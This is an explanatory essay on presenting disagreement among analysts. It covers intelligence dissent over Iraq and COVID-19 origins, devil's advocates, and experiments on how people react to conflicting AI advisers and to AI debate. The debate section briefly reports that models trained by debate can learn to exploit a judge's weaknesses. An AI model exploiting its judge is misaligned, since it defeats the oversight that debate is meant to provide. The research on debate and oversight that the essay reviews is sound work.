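In July 2003 reporters asked how President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, could have been unaware of INR's doubts about the uranium. A senior administration official answered, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003).

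This doesn't explain what happened to the dissent about the tubes, which reached Bush in a one-page summary of the estimate. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reports that Tenet gave Bush the summary in early October 2002 and that Bush read it while Tenet was there. The summary stated that INR and the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely to be for conventional weapons. On 7 October Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Iraq had tried to buy tubes and other equipment "needed for gas centrifuges", and, by Waas's account, neither he nor the vice president told the public about the disagreement.

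Waas relies partly on unnamed officials, but the WMD Commission also quotes a President's Summary that contained INR's dissent. According to the Commission, the CIA kept telling senior policymakers about the disagreement, but also suggested that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". This rebuttal was very hard to disprove, because anyone who accepted it could dismiss almost any evidence for rockets as part of the deception.

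It is unclear how many senators read the full estimate before they voted on the war in October 2002. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six had. In The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a survey published in 2007, 22 claimed to have read it, and a spokeswoman for the Intelligence Committee's chairman said no record existed. Senators who read it reached different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said the findings were enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons.

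#### What the inquiries found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It thought the rocket programme best explained the tubes, though it noted some inconsistencies, such as Iraq's acceptance of lower-quality tubes for the same rockets. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the Senate committee thought the intelligence available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

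INR was therefore right on both questions in the table, and the Energy Department was right on one. But the summary contains no dissent from the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and those were wrong too.

The Iraq case doesn't show that recorded dissent is useless, because we can't know what Bush or Congress would have done if the agencies had agreed completely, and the decision to go to war depended on much more than the tubes. Later investigators could use the record to work out who had been right and why, which they could not have done from a text that gave only the view of "most" agencies. A company can use its AI analysts' first answers in the same way.

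ICD 203's standards for analysts, which followed the Iraq failure, also include "analysis of alternatives". In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether people could apply the standards consistently when grading reports. With basic training, graders were fairly consistent, and their scores correlated at least moderately with experts' scores. The experiments didn't test whether higher-scoring reports are more accurate.

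### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies handled a later disagreement more openly. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of their views on how the first person caught the virus that causes COVID-19. The summary gave the number of agencies on each side and each side's confidence level, instead of just saying "most agencies". The table shows the agencies' positions through the CIA's announcement of January 2025.

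| Date | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Laboratory-associated incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (low confidence) | One agency, the FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy and CIA (low) | One agency |

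ODNI's summary also attributed the disagreement largely to how the agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, and how they treated the gaps in both. This explanation is much more useful than a count of the agencies on each side, because readers can see that early patient records from Wuhan might do far more than another agency's vote to settle the question.

People following the news could easily miss the confidence levels. In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal first reported the Energy Department's change under the headline "Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says". The headline omitted the department's low confidence, which the article reported. Two days later the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Fox News that the bureau had long thought a laboratory incident most likely. White House officials replied that the government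 had reached no consensus. All of these statements were accurate, but none gave the full picture on its own.

The number of agencies in the table favouring a laboratory incident rose from one to three between 2021 and 2025, but this isn't a reliable measure of new evidence, because the CIA's change in January 2025 came from a fresh look at existing material. The agency still considered both origins plausible, and "more likely" with low confidence could mean that it had moved from 50 percent to 55. None of the agencies published a percentage. ODNI's report of June 2023 mentioned that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons, but didn't give the reasons. The two together would make a stronger case than either alone if each had separate evidence, but a weaker case than the count suggests if each had rejected the other's evidence.

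In April 2025 the White House published a web page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19", which presented the question as settled. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared information the group had requested. As with Iraq, a careful statement of disagreement lost its qualifications once it left the agencies. A synthesiser can make this a little harder by putting the disagreement in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that anyone who quotes only the conclusion has to cut the disagreement deliberately.

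### Devil's advocates

A footnote can record dissent only if someone actually disagrees. If nobody does, an organisation can assign someone to argue the opposing case as a devil's advocate. The role began as an office of the Catholic Church, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood.

Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate office after the Arab attack of October 1973, which its analysts had judged unlikely. The office criticises the analysts' work and writes papers arguing for the opposite conclusion. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, has described the office's staff as experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and has said their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision makers. Experienced officers are harder to ignore than junior critics, and sending papers directly to senior readers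 prevents others from stopping them on the way up. Israel was still surprised when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. That one failure doesn't show that the office is useless, because nobody can count the surprises it may have helped to avoid.

The Dutch Defence Intelligence and Security Service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Claver, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, describes an office that works independently, reports directly to the service's director and stays in close contact with the analysts. The office began by reviewing intelligence reports and later also reviewed the service's methods and organisation. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, conclude that it gives managers valuable feedback. This is some evidence that the office helps, though managers can value feedback that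 doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

A red team may be told to attack an analysis, or it may simply take a fresh look, as one of the CIA's red teams did on Abbottabad. Readers therefore need to know a red team's instructions before weighing its estimate.

#### Assigned and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere and assigned dissenters in experiments published in 2001. In one experiment, groups discussed a problem with either a member who sincerely held a minority view or one whom the experimenters had openly asked to play devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate really held the view, some knew that the advocate held the opposite view, and some didn't know what the advocate believed. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than the advocate did in any of these three conditions.

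The result for the first version is the most surprising, because that advocate believed the case and the group knew it. Apparently the role itself weakened the effect. One explanation is that sincere dissent makes people wonder whether they are wrong themselves, while they treat a devil's advocate's case as an exercise. In related work, Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

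These experiments measured how people thought and how many solutions they produced, not whether they reached correct decisions. They also compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter, who may not be available. If all four analysts in the supplier example agree, the company can only choose between an assigned objection and no objection.

### How to weigh a case made to order

An AI analyst's unprompted dissent is evidence even before anyone reads its reasons. In the earlier 8 to 6 vote, each vote multiplied the odds of the answer it supported by 7/3. But an analyst told to argue that the supplier is sound will do so whether the supplier is sound or compromised, so the fact that it argues this way doesn't change the odds.

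If a synthesiser averages in an assigned dissenter's estimate, a number that reflects no analyst's assessment can change the decision. Suppose three analysts each put the likelihood of compromise at 30 percent, which is above the 25 percent line, so the company should disconnect. The designer then adds a devil's advocate, which answers 5 percent. The mean of the four estimates is 23.75 percent, so the company stays connected.

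The advocate can still find facts that matter. If it points out that the intruder's file is older than the supplier's update, the company can check the dates, and the fact is as useful as if a sincere dissenter had found it. The right procedure is to leave the advocate's percentage out of the pool, give its facts to the other analysts and ask them for new estimates.

A weak case can be informative too. If a capable model searches hard for reasons to think the supplier is sound and finds only its good reputation, that slightly strengthens the case against it. But the reader has to know how hard the model searched, and a model can write fluently even when it has found almost nothing.

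The advocate's own confidence is a poor guide. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the main evidence of overconfidence comes from debates between two copies of one model. Exactly one copy can win, so their chances must add up to 100 percent. If each puts its own chance above 50 percent, at least one must be overconfident. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the debate, and the researchers' panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions.

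### Showing people an argument against the AI

The AI counterpart of a printed dissent is an explanation of why another model disagrees. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether this reduces overreliance. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same prediction for each review from a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20. About 45 people were in each of four groups:

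- One group saw only the prediction.
- Another also saw an explanation, in which the words that supported the prediction were highlighted.
- A third group saw that explanation and then a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words highlighted.
- The last group saw the first model's evidence for and against its own prediction.

Reingold and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person accepted. People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than those who saw one model's evidence on both sides (p = 0.009), so the benefit didn't come merely from having more to read. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people did not accept more wrong predictions with a single explanation than with no explanation.

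The people who saw the dissent were not significantly more accurate overall. Reingold and colleagues present this as good news, since accuracy would have fallen if the dissent had only made people reject correct predictions. But it also suggests that the dissent led people to reject some correct predictions along with the wrong ones. A person who rejects one more of the eight wrong predictions and one more of the twelve correct ones ends up with the same score. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. In the supplier example, wrongly staying connected is the worse mistake, so a dissent that leads the company to question a mistaken judgment of "sound" could be worthwhile even if it also raises a few needless doubts.

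The experiment also used reviews that favoured the opposing case. The researchers drew all 20 from the roughly 10 percent of the test set on which the two models disagreed, and chose them so that the first model would often be wrong. On its usual mix of reviews, that model was right 87 percent of the time, so arguing against every one of its predictions would usually mean arguing for the wrong answer.

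The second model's dissent counts as sincere here because the model reached the opposite prediction without being instructed to disagree. But the same paper also describes ways to build a model that disagrees with the first on any particular case. Participants in the experiment read, "Another model predicts that this review is [real/deceptive]." That sentence would still be literally true of a model built to disagree, but it would mislead the reader about how much weight the disagreement deserves.

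### Two AIs argue before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method called debate, which assigns two AI systems to argue for opposite answers and has a person or a weaker model decide between them. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a false argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

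Early results on debate depended heavily on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. But also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that human judges assessed COVID-19 claims about 10 percent more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

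Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and then chose again.

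| What human judges experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI advocate, whom they could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the first change, in the debate group, was statistically significant (p = 0.028). It is encouraging, but that group started well below the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about that level even if the debate had merely confused people into guessing. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 people for the debate and 80 for the single advocate, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

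Even so, the null result for a single advocate matters for AI panels, because a lone devil's advocate in a report is much like a consultant: it argues one side and nobody answers it. On this evidence, a designer who assigns an analyst to argue one side should probably assign the opposing side too.

Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In the pooled debate data, 61.3 percent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 percent of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were just over a quarter of the total. Combining several judges' answers by vote raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Letting judges discuss a debate after reading it did not help.

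AI judges gained much less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models barely changed or improved too little to rule out chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. These judges are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they already knew many of the answers, which left little room for improvement. Even so, staging a debate may not help a synthesiser pick the right side. Carro and colleagues review other work from 2026, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that models trained by debate can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

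A debate also gives both sides the same space and an equally skilled advocate, however weak one side's evidence is. That suits an experiment where the judge knows that exactly one of two statements is true, but in a report to a company it can easily produce false balance.

### Labelling the opposing case

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, two copies of one model debated each other. The researchers required each copy to stick to a consistent line of argument because the two might otherwise have converged on the same position. Someone who read only the transcript might conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 was divided about supersonic aircraft, when one copy was defending a false statement because it was its turn to do so.

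Readers of a panel's report need to know whether a dissenting analyst believes the view or was told to argue for it, because the same reasons can appear in both cases. If one analyst believes a supplier is sound and the others don't, the company should ask why a competent analyst disagrees. If the analyst was told to argue that the supplier is sound, the company should check whether the argument contains any fact that the other analysts missed, and ignore the rest.

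A short label can do this. For an assigned case, it might read, "We instructed this analyst to argue that the supplier is sound. Before the instruction, it put the likelihood of compromise at 85 percent." The second sentence matters because the advocate may have its own view, and asking for it first takes almost no extra work. If the analyst had put the likelihood at 15 percent before the instruction, the report should present that answer as a real dissent, in the analyst's original words. Nemeth's results suggest that making a sincere dissenter the advocate would only make the dissent easier to dismiss.

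Some prompts fall between the two kinds. "Check this analysis for errors" lets a model report that it found none, whereas "give the strongest objection" requires it to object. Quoting the instruction is safer than summarising it as "a skeptical review", which could describe either prompt.

People may think less carefully about an objection labelled as assigned. Without the label, though, the company would mistake the objection for an analyst's own judgement, and once it found out, it would have reason to doubt the sincere dissents as well. The label should also stay with the argument when someone shortens the report. The public paper on Iraq kept the dissenters' opinion about the tubes but dropped their names, so readers could not tell how much that opinion was worth.

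## How do people react to AI advisers that disagree?

In the supplier example, the company can see from the labels where each objection came from, but someone still has to decide what to do about four conflicting answers. Since 2024, researchers have given people conflicting AI advice and measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of a person's final decisions that are right. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. *Trust* is what people think of an adviser, usually measured by questionnaire.

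Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance can vary separately. Someone who accepts every answer from an adviser that is right 75 percent of the time will be 75 percent accurate, which may be better than she could manage alone, but she will also accept every one of its mistakes. Someone else may tell researchers that she distrusts the adviser but follow it anyway. Some studies score appropriate reliance as the share of right decisions, so a person can raise her score by following a good adviser more often, without getting better at noticing its errors.

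### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested 348 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person predicted one of three things: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants gave their own answer, read the advisers' answers and reasons one at a time, and then answered again. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64 percent of the time on average.

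Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by checking features such as age and education one after another. The researchers kept only trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, so every adviser was 70 percent accurate. GPT-4o then turned the three features that had most influenced each prediction into a short explanation. Because larger panels never contained better advisers, adviser accuracy can't explain differences between panel sizes. But participants read fluent accounts of very simple calculations, and a decision tree can't find a decisive fact in a log the way an AI analyst might.

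People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the extra advisers.

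Larger panels didn't make people follow advice much more overall. Whether the panel was unanimous mattered far more. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer differed from the panel's switched to it in 84 percent of unanimous cases and 44 percent of split ones. The rates were lower for reoffending (56 and 28 percent) and dating (63 and 35 percent), but they also fell sharply when the panel split.

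With five advisers, a 4 to 1 split still improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, while a 3 to 2 split did not improve it on any. A single dissenter also made people less likely to switch answers on the reoffending task (38 percent, compared with 67 percent for a unanimous panel) and the dating task (42 percent, compared with 65 percent). The drop on the income task, from 88 to 74 percent, could have been due to chance.

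Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor result for 3 to 2 splits to confusion, but a simpler explanation is that people had little to gain from the panel. If the advisers' errors were independent, three votes against two would be worth no more than one adviser's opinion. People mostly kept their own answers in these cases, and on two tasks they became less confident, which seems sensible. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them, but when the researchers asked everyone afterwards whether the AI support had been confusing, the average for five advisers was a little over 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, not significantly different from the average for a single adviser.

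### Did dissent help people spot mistakes?

Dissent made people much more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority was wrong. On income, they did so 60 percent of the time against a split panel of three, compared with 21 percent against a unanimous one. But dissent also made them less willing to accept the majority's answer when it was right. The table shows how often people switched from their first answer to the majority's. The figures for wrong majorities are 100 percent minus the published rate at which people kept correct answers.

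| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Within each kind of panel, the rates at which participants followed right and wrong majorities differed by at most 11 percentage points, and in two kinds they followed wrong majorities more often. Dissent made participants less likely to follow the majority but not much better at telling whether it was right. The figures for unanimous panels that were wrong are rough, since each participant probably saw only a few.

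### A quiz tournament where agreement was reliable

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a much more encouraging result. Twenty-three experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates chosen from a pool of 16. On the relevant questions, the people on each team first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, stated confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

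The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4 percent. Together they reached 81.7 percent, more than the 77.6 percent they would have scored by always taking the better of the two AI answers, so the people contributed something beyond what the AIs provided.

Teams relied mainly on whether the AIs agreed. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45 percent of the time, even if one AI was right. An observer who coded the teams' reasons for revising their answers found that they cited AI agreement for 55 percent of the revisions, and all of those revisions were correct. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent overall.

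This is compatible with what Tsuchiya and Baba found, partly because the questions were different. Their participants chose between two answers, so any two advisers that were both wrong had to agree. A quiz question has many wrong answers, so two wrong advisers are less likely to agree. Suppose two advisers are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 36 percent of questions and both wrong on 16 percent. With only two possible answers, they agree in both cases, and their shared answer is right 69 percent of the time. If their answers match only one time in ten when both are wrong, a shared answer is right 96 percent of the time. Whether the supplier was compromised is a yes-or-no question, so agreement about it is weaker evidence than agreement on a quiz answer.

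The players were also experts, and over the rounds they saw which AIs did well. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27 to 75 percent. The Japanese participants, by contrast, learned the correct answers to only three practice cases.

Agreement among AI advisers can be a good guide on average and still cause overreliance. In the Japanese experiment, unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, and following them improved people's accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks. Participants relied on the panels too much in the minority of cases where the whole panel was wrong. A person who always follows a unanimous panel may be doing the best she can, but she will get those cases wrong.

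In the tournament, teams also failed to adopt a right answer from one AI 64.5 percent of the time when the other AI repeated their own wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* attributes this to confirmation bias, and found that the most skilled teams were especially prone to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If the company's head of security already suspects the supplier, a two-to-two panel gives her two analysts she can cite in support of that suspicion.

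### Were people reacting to disagreement or to worse advice?

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) report an earlier set of experiments on how people react when a second opinion contradicts an AI. They asked American crowd workers whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Participants saw an AI model's answer for every review, and 15 of those answers were right. Most participants also saw a second opinion from other crowd workers.

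In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI and increased underreliance, without significantly changing accuracy. In the second, with 516 people, accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. Telling some of these participants that the second opinion came from another AI made no significant difference to how much they relied on the first one. That suggests people care more about what a second opinion says than about who supposedly gave it. The result isn't direct evidence about panels of AIs, because the opinions attributed to a second AI came from the same crowd workers as the other second opinions.

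These participants may also not have decided carefully. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, which is far too little time to read 20 reviews of almost 300 words each. Many must have skimmed the reviews and relied on the advice.

In a third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked at least once relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but not when it was right. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, and people who choose to ask may differ from people who don't. Still, a decision maker who asks for another view when something looks odd may use it better than one who gets it every time.

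In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out that when advisers disagreed in experiments like these, the advice was usually worse too, so nobody could tell whether people were responding to the disagreement or to the quality of the advice. In the film review experiment, some people saw opinions from the most contrary crowd workers, who agreed with the AI on only about 6 of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was wrong on just 5, at least 9 of these workers' 14 disagreements must have been their own mistakes.

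The Japanese experiment has the same problem, because the researchers did not choose which cases would divide the panel. The trees probably disagreed on harder cases. Before reading any advice, participants rated their confidence at 3.90 out of 6 on income cases that a panel of three would agree about, and at 3.47 on cases that would split it. Lower confidence should have made people more willing to take advice, so it doesn't explain why they took less of it. But the split panels may also have given less convincing reasons.

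Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the two. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 made three assessments of each car, one from its photographs, one from its specifications, and one from both. The third assessment was the AI's advice. Some participants saw only this advice, and others also saw the two partial assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right.

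| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed: people followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agreed: people overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed: people followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagreed: people overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial assessments agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that showing these assessments would help most when they conflicted.

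Participants' overall accuracy was 61.8 percent when they saw only the AI's advice and 66.9 percent when they also saw the partial assessments and written explanations. They would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. So anything that made them follow it more often was likely to raise their accuracy, but would have lowered the accuracy of people who knew more about cars than the AI did.

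This is good evidence that people treat agreement as confirmation even when it provides none. It doesn't show that they are wrong to pay attention to agreement in general, because unanimous panels are usually right more often than divided ones. The results for wrong advice are based on only 16 cars, 8 for each kind of case.

It is unclear why disagreement reduced reliance in the film experiments but not here. One possibility is that the film participants saw an outsider contradict the AI, whereas the car buyers saw a single system weigh two conflicting assessments and reach a verdict. The car buyers may have assumed that the system had already dealt with the conflict. If so, when a synthesiser gives a firm conclusion and then lists the analysts' conflicting answers, readers might notice the disagreement but rely on the conclusion just as much.

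### Does disagreement reduce trust?

Disagreement can make an AI seem less capable, at least when one AI contradicts itself. For *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people in the United States and Britain one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The passages came from ChatGPT, with some editing. Some gave the United Kingdom, which the researchers treated as the right answer, and others gave Germany. Readers who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable than readers whose passages agreed.

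Conflict also seems to have made people read more carefully. After adjusting for how many passages were right and which came first, Lee and colleagues found that readers of conflicting passages scored higher on questions about the text. The benefit was significant for people given two passages but not for those given three. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

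Sixteen people who had known the right answer read two or three passages that all gave a wrong one, and 15 of them then answered wrongly. When one of three passages was right, 11 out of 16 people who had known the answer then answered wrongly. The numbers are small, and the final question was partly a reading test, so some people may have reported what the passages said rather than what they believed.

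Readers have good reason to doubt an AI that names two different countries in answer to one factual question, so lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result. But the researchers also resampled their data to simulate AI models of different accuracy. Showing two passages lowered people's opinion of the AI less as its accuracy rose, while showing three lowered it by about the same amount regardless of accuracy. Someone who always sees three passages may therefore underrate a very capable model.

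Other evidence suggests the loss of trust is avoidable. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing several responses from one model had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought it was. Users compared the responses to check them, and didn't always take disagreement as a bad sign. Some variety made the model seem more knowledgeable. Reactions may depend on the question, because people often want several perspectives on a matter of taste or judgement, but only one answer to a factual question, such as one about Nobel laureates.

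Studies of human advisers have also found mixed effects. Mishra and colleagues cite work by David Budescu and others in which people were less confident in combined advice the more the advisers disagreed. Tsuchiya and Baba review studies which found that disagreement can weaken trust and cause confusion, but sometimes makes the final decision more accurate. People also tend to pick the adviser they like best, which rarely works better than averaging the advice.

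People may react differently when one adviser contradicts itself than when several advisers disagree. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests that when one adviser gives contradictory advice about similar problems, people may use the advice while growing suspicious of the adviser. The Nobel readers were in roughly this position, since all their passages came from one AI assistant. A reader who sees four different models disagree might lose faith in all of them, or only in the ones she thinks are wrong. None of these experiments compared the two situations.

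Tsuchiya and Baba tried to make the advisers seem more human by giving one set of three-member panels photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational tone. People rated these panels as more useful on the dating task, but neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly on any task. Companies that give their agents names and personalities may please some users, but this evidence gives them no reason to expect better decisions.

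### Several forecasts on one chart

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public often saw forecasts from competing models. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 48 forecast displays that showed uncertainty. Fourteen compared several models or scenarios, and 29 showed a range around a forecast.

*Striking a Balance* (2024) tested which kind of display helps people more. Participants saw real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, described only as deaths from "a type of disease", and predicted the number four weeks ahead. Some saw a line for every model, which could be more than 40 lines. Others saw a summary such as a shaded band. A third kind of chart showed one line from each of eight clusters of forecasts.

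The eight-line chart worked best. In the first experiment, with 695 people, it made people's predictions about 16 percent more accurate than showing every line did, and they were less surprised by what happened. The researchers had tested this chart later than the others and on a younger group, so they repeated the comparison with 389 new people. This time the improvement was about 11 percent and barely statistically significant. Trust differed little between most of the charts, so showing the public that forecasters disagreed doesn't seem to have made the forecasts much less credible.

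A designer could use the same method to summarise 30 AI analysts, but it might create false balance because each cluster gets one line, whether it contains twenty forecasts or one. This keeps outliers visible, but the chart would need to show how many analysts each line represents.

Summary bands have a different fault. They can mislead people about how forecasts are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 440 Americans climate forecasts as either individual lines or a band with a line through the middle, and asked what pattern the forecasts formed. People who saw the band tended to assume that most forecasts lay near the middle, with fewer towards the edges, even when that was untrue. People who saw 22 separate lines were better at recognising the real pattern. Nine lines also worked better than bands in several comparisons, but worse than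 22 at revealing two separate clusters.

The estimates in the supplier example form two clusters. A bar from 12 to 88 percent with a mark at 50 would make many readers think the typical analyst was near 50, when none was. Four dots would take up no more room and wouldn't create that impression.

In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues used thicker or bolder lines for forecasts that had many neighbours. People could still recognise the overall pattern, but when the outlying forecasts were very faint, they thought the range of plausible outcomes was narrower. Fading a lone dissenter on a chart could therefore understate the disagreement, even though the dissent is still visible. The climate study measured only what people saw in the charts, so it doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions.

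### Who has taken part

| Study | People | Source of the conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Baba | 348 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site | Decision trees, with explanations by GPT-4o |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | 23 experienced trivia players | Two AI systems per team, from a pool of 16 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 people with some experience of buying or judging used cars | Separate assessments by GPT-5.1 |
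| Lu and colleagues | 1,280 American crowd workers | One AI model and other crowd workers |
| Lee and colleagues | 252 people in the United States and Britain | Passages from ChatGPT |

Only the trivia players were experts at their task, and only they had advice from several different systems built on large language models. Those models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The car study excluded professional dealers and appraisers. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, doctors or people responsible for a company's security. The War College officials in the earlier experiment on confidence were much closer to real decision makers, but they read about disagreement among human analysts.

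The stakes were low too. Participants in the film study could earn a bonus of at most one dollar for all 20 answers, while a company that misjudges its supplier may lose a great deal and have to explain why. Accountability could make people more careful when the panel is divided, or it could lead them to follow the majority because that choice is easier to defend.

In four of the five studies, the advisers gave answers without any likelihood. The trivia teams saw a confidence score beside each AI's answer, but the AIs were answering quiz questions, not estimating the chance of a single event. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how people would react to estimates of 12, 18, 82 and 88 percent. Nor could any of the participants ask an adviser why its answer was so different from the others, as Obama did with Morell.

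## What should a report on divided AI analyses contain?

The writer of a report has to answer the reader's likely questions in advance. In the supplier example, a synthesiser could report the estimates of 12, 18, 82 and 88 percent in at least five accurate ways.

| Format | What the company reads |
|---|---|
| One pooled number | "The likelihood that the supplier was the way in is 50 percent." |
| Range | "The likelihood is between 12 and 88 percent." |
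| Vote count | "Two analysts think the supplier was the way in, and two think it was not." |
| Leading view with a dissent | "The supplier was probably the way in (85 percent). Two of the four analysts disagree and answer about 15 percent." |
| Positions grouped by crux | "Two analysts think the intruder's file came with the supplier's update, and answer 82 and 88 percent. Two think it arrived later, and answer 12 and 18. The supplier's build records would probably show who is right." |

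The pooled number is enough for a company that has to act immediately. But it doesn't show that the analyses were divided, so the company may skip a check that was worth paying for.

A range shows how far apart the analysts are but not where most of them stand, and a reader with a preference can pick the end that suits her. It also tends to widen as the panel grows, because adding an analyst can extend the range but never shorten it. A company that doubles its panel may therefore see more disagreement even though the evidence is the same.

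The vote count shows the company that the panel is evenly divided, but not how sure each analyst is. Votes also usually divide at 50 percent, which is the wrong threshold for this decision. Analysts who put the probability that the supplier was the way in at 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent would all vote that it probably was not, though each estimate is high enough to justify disconnecting it.

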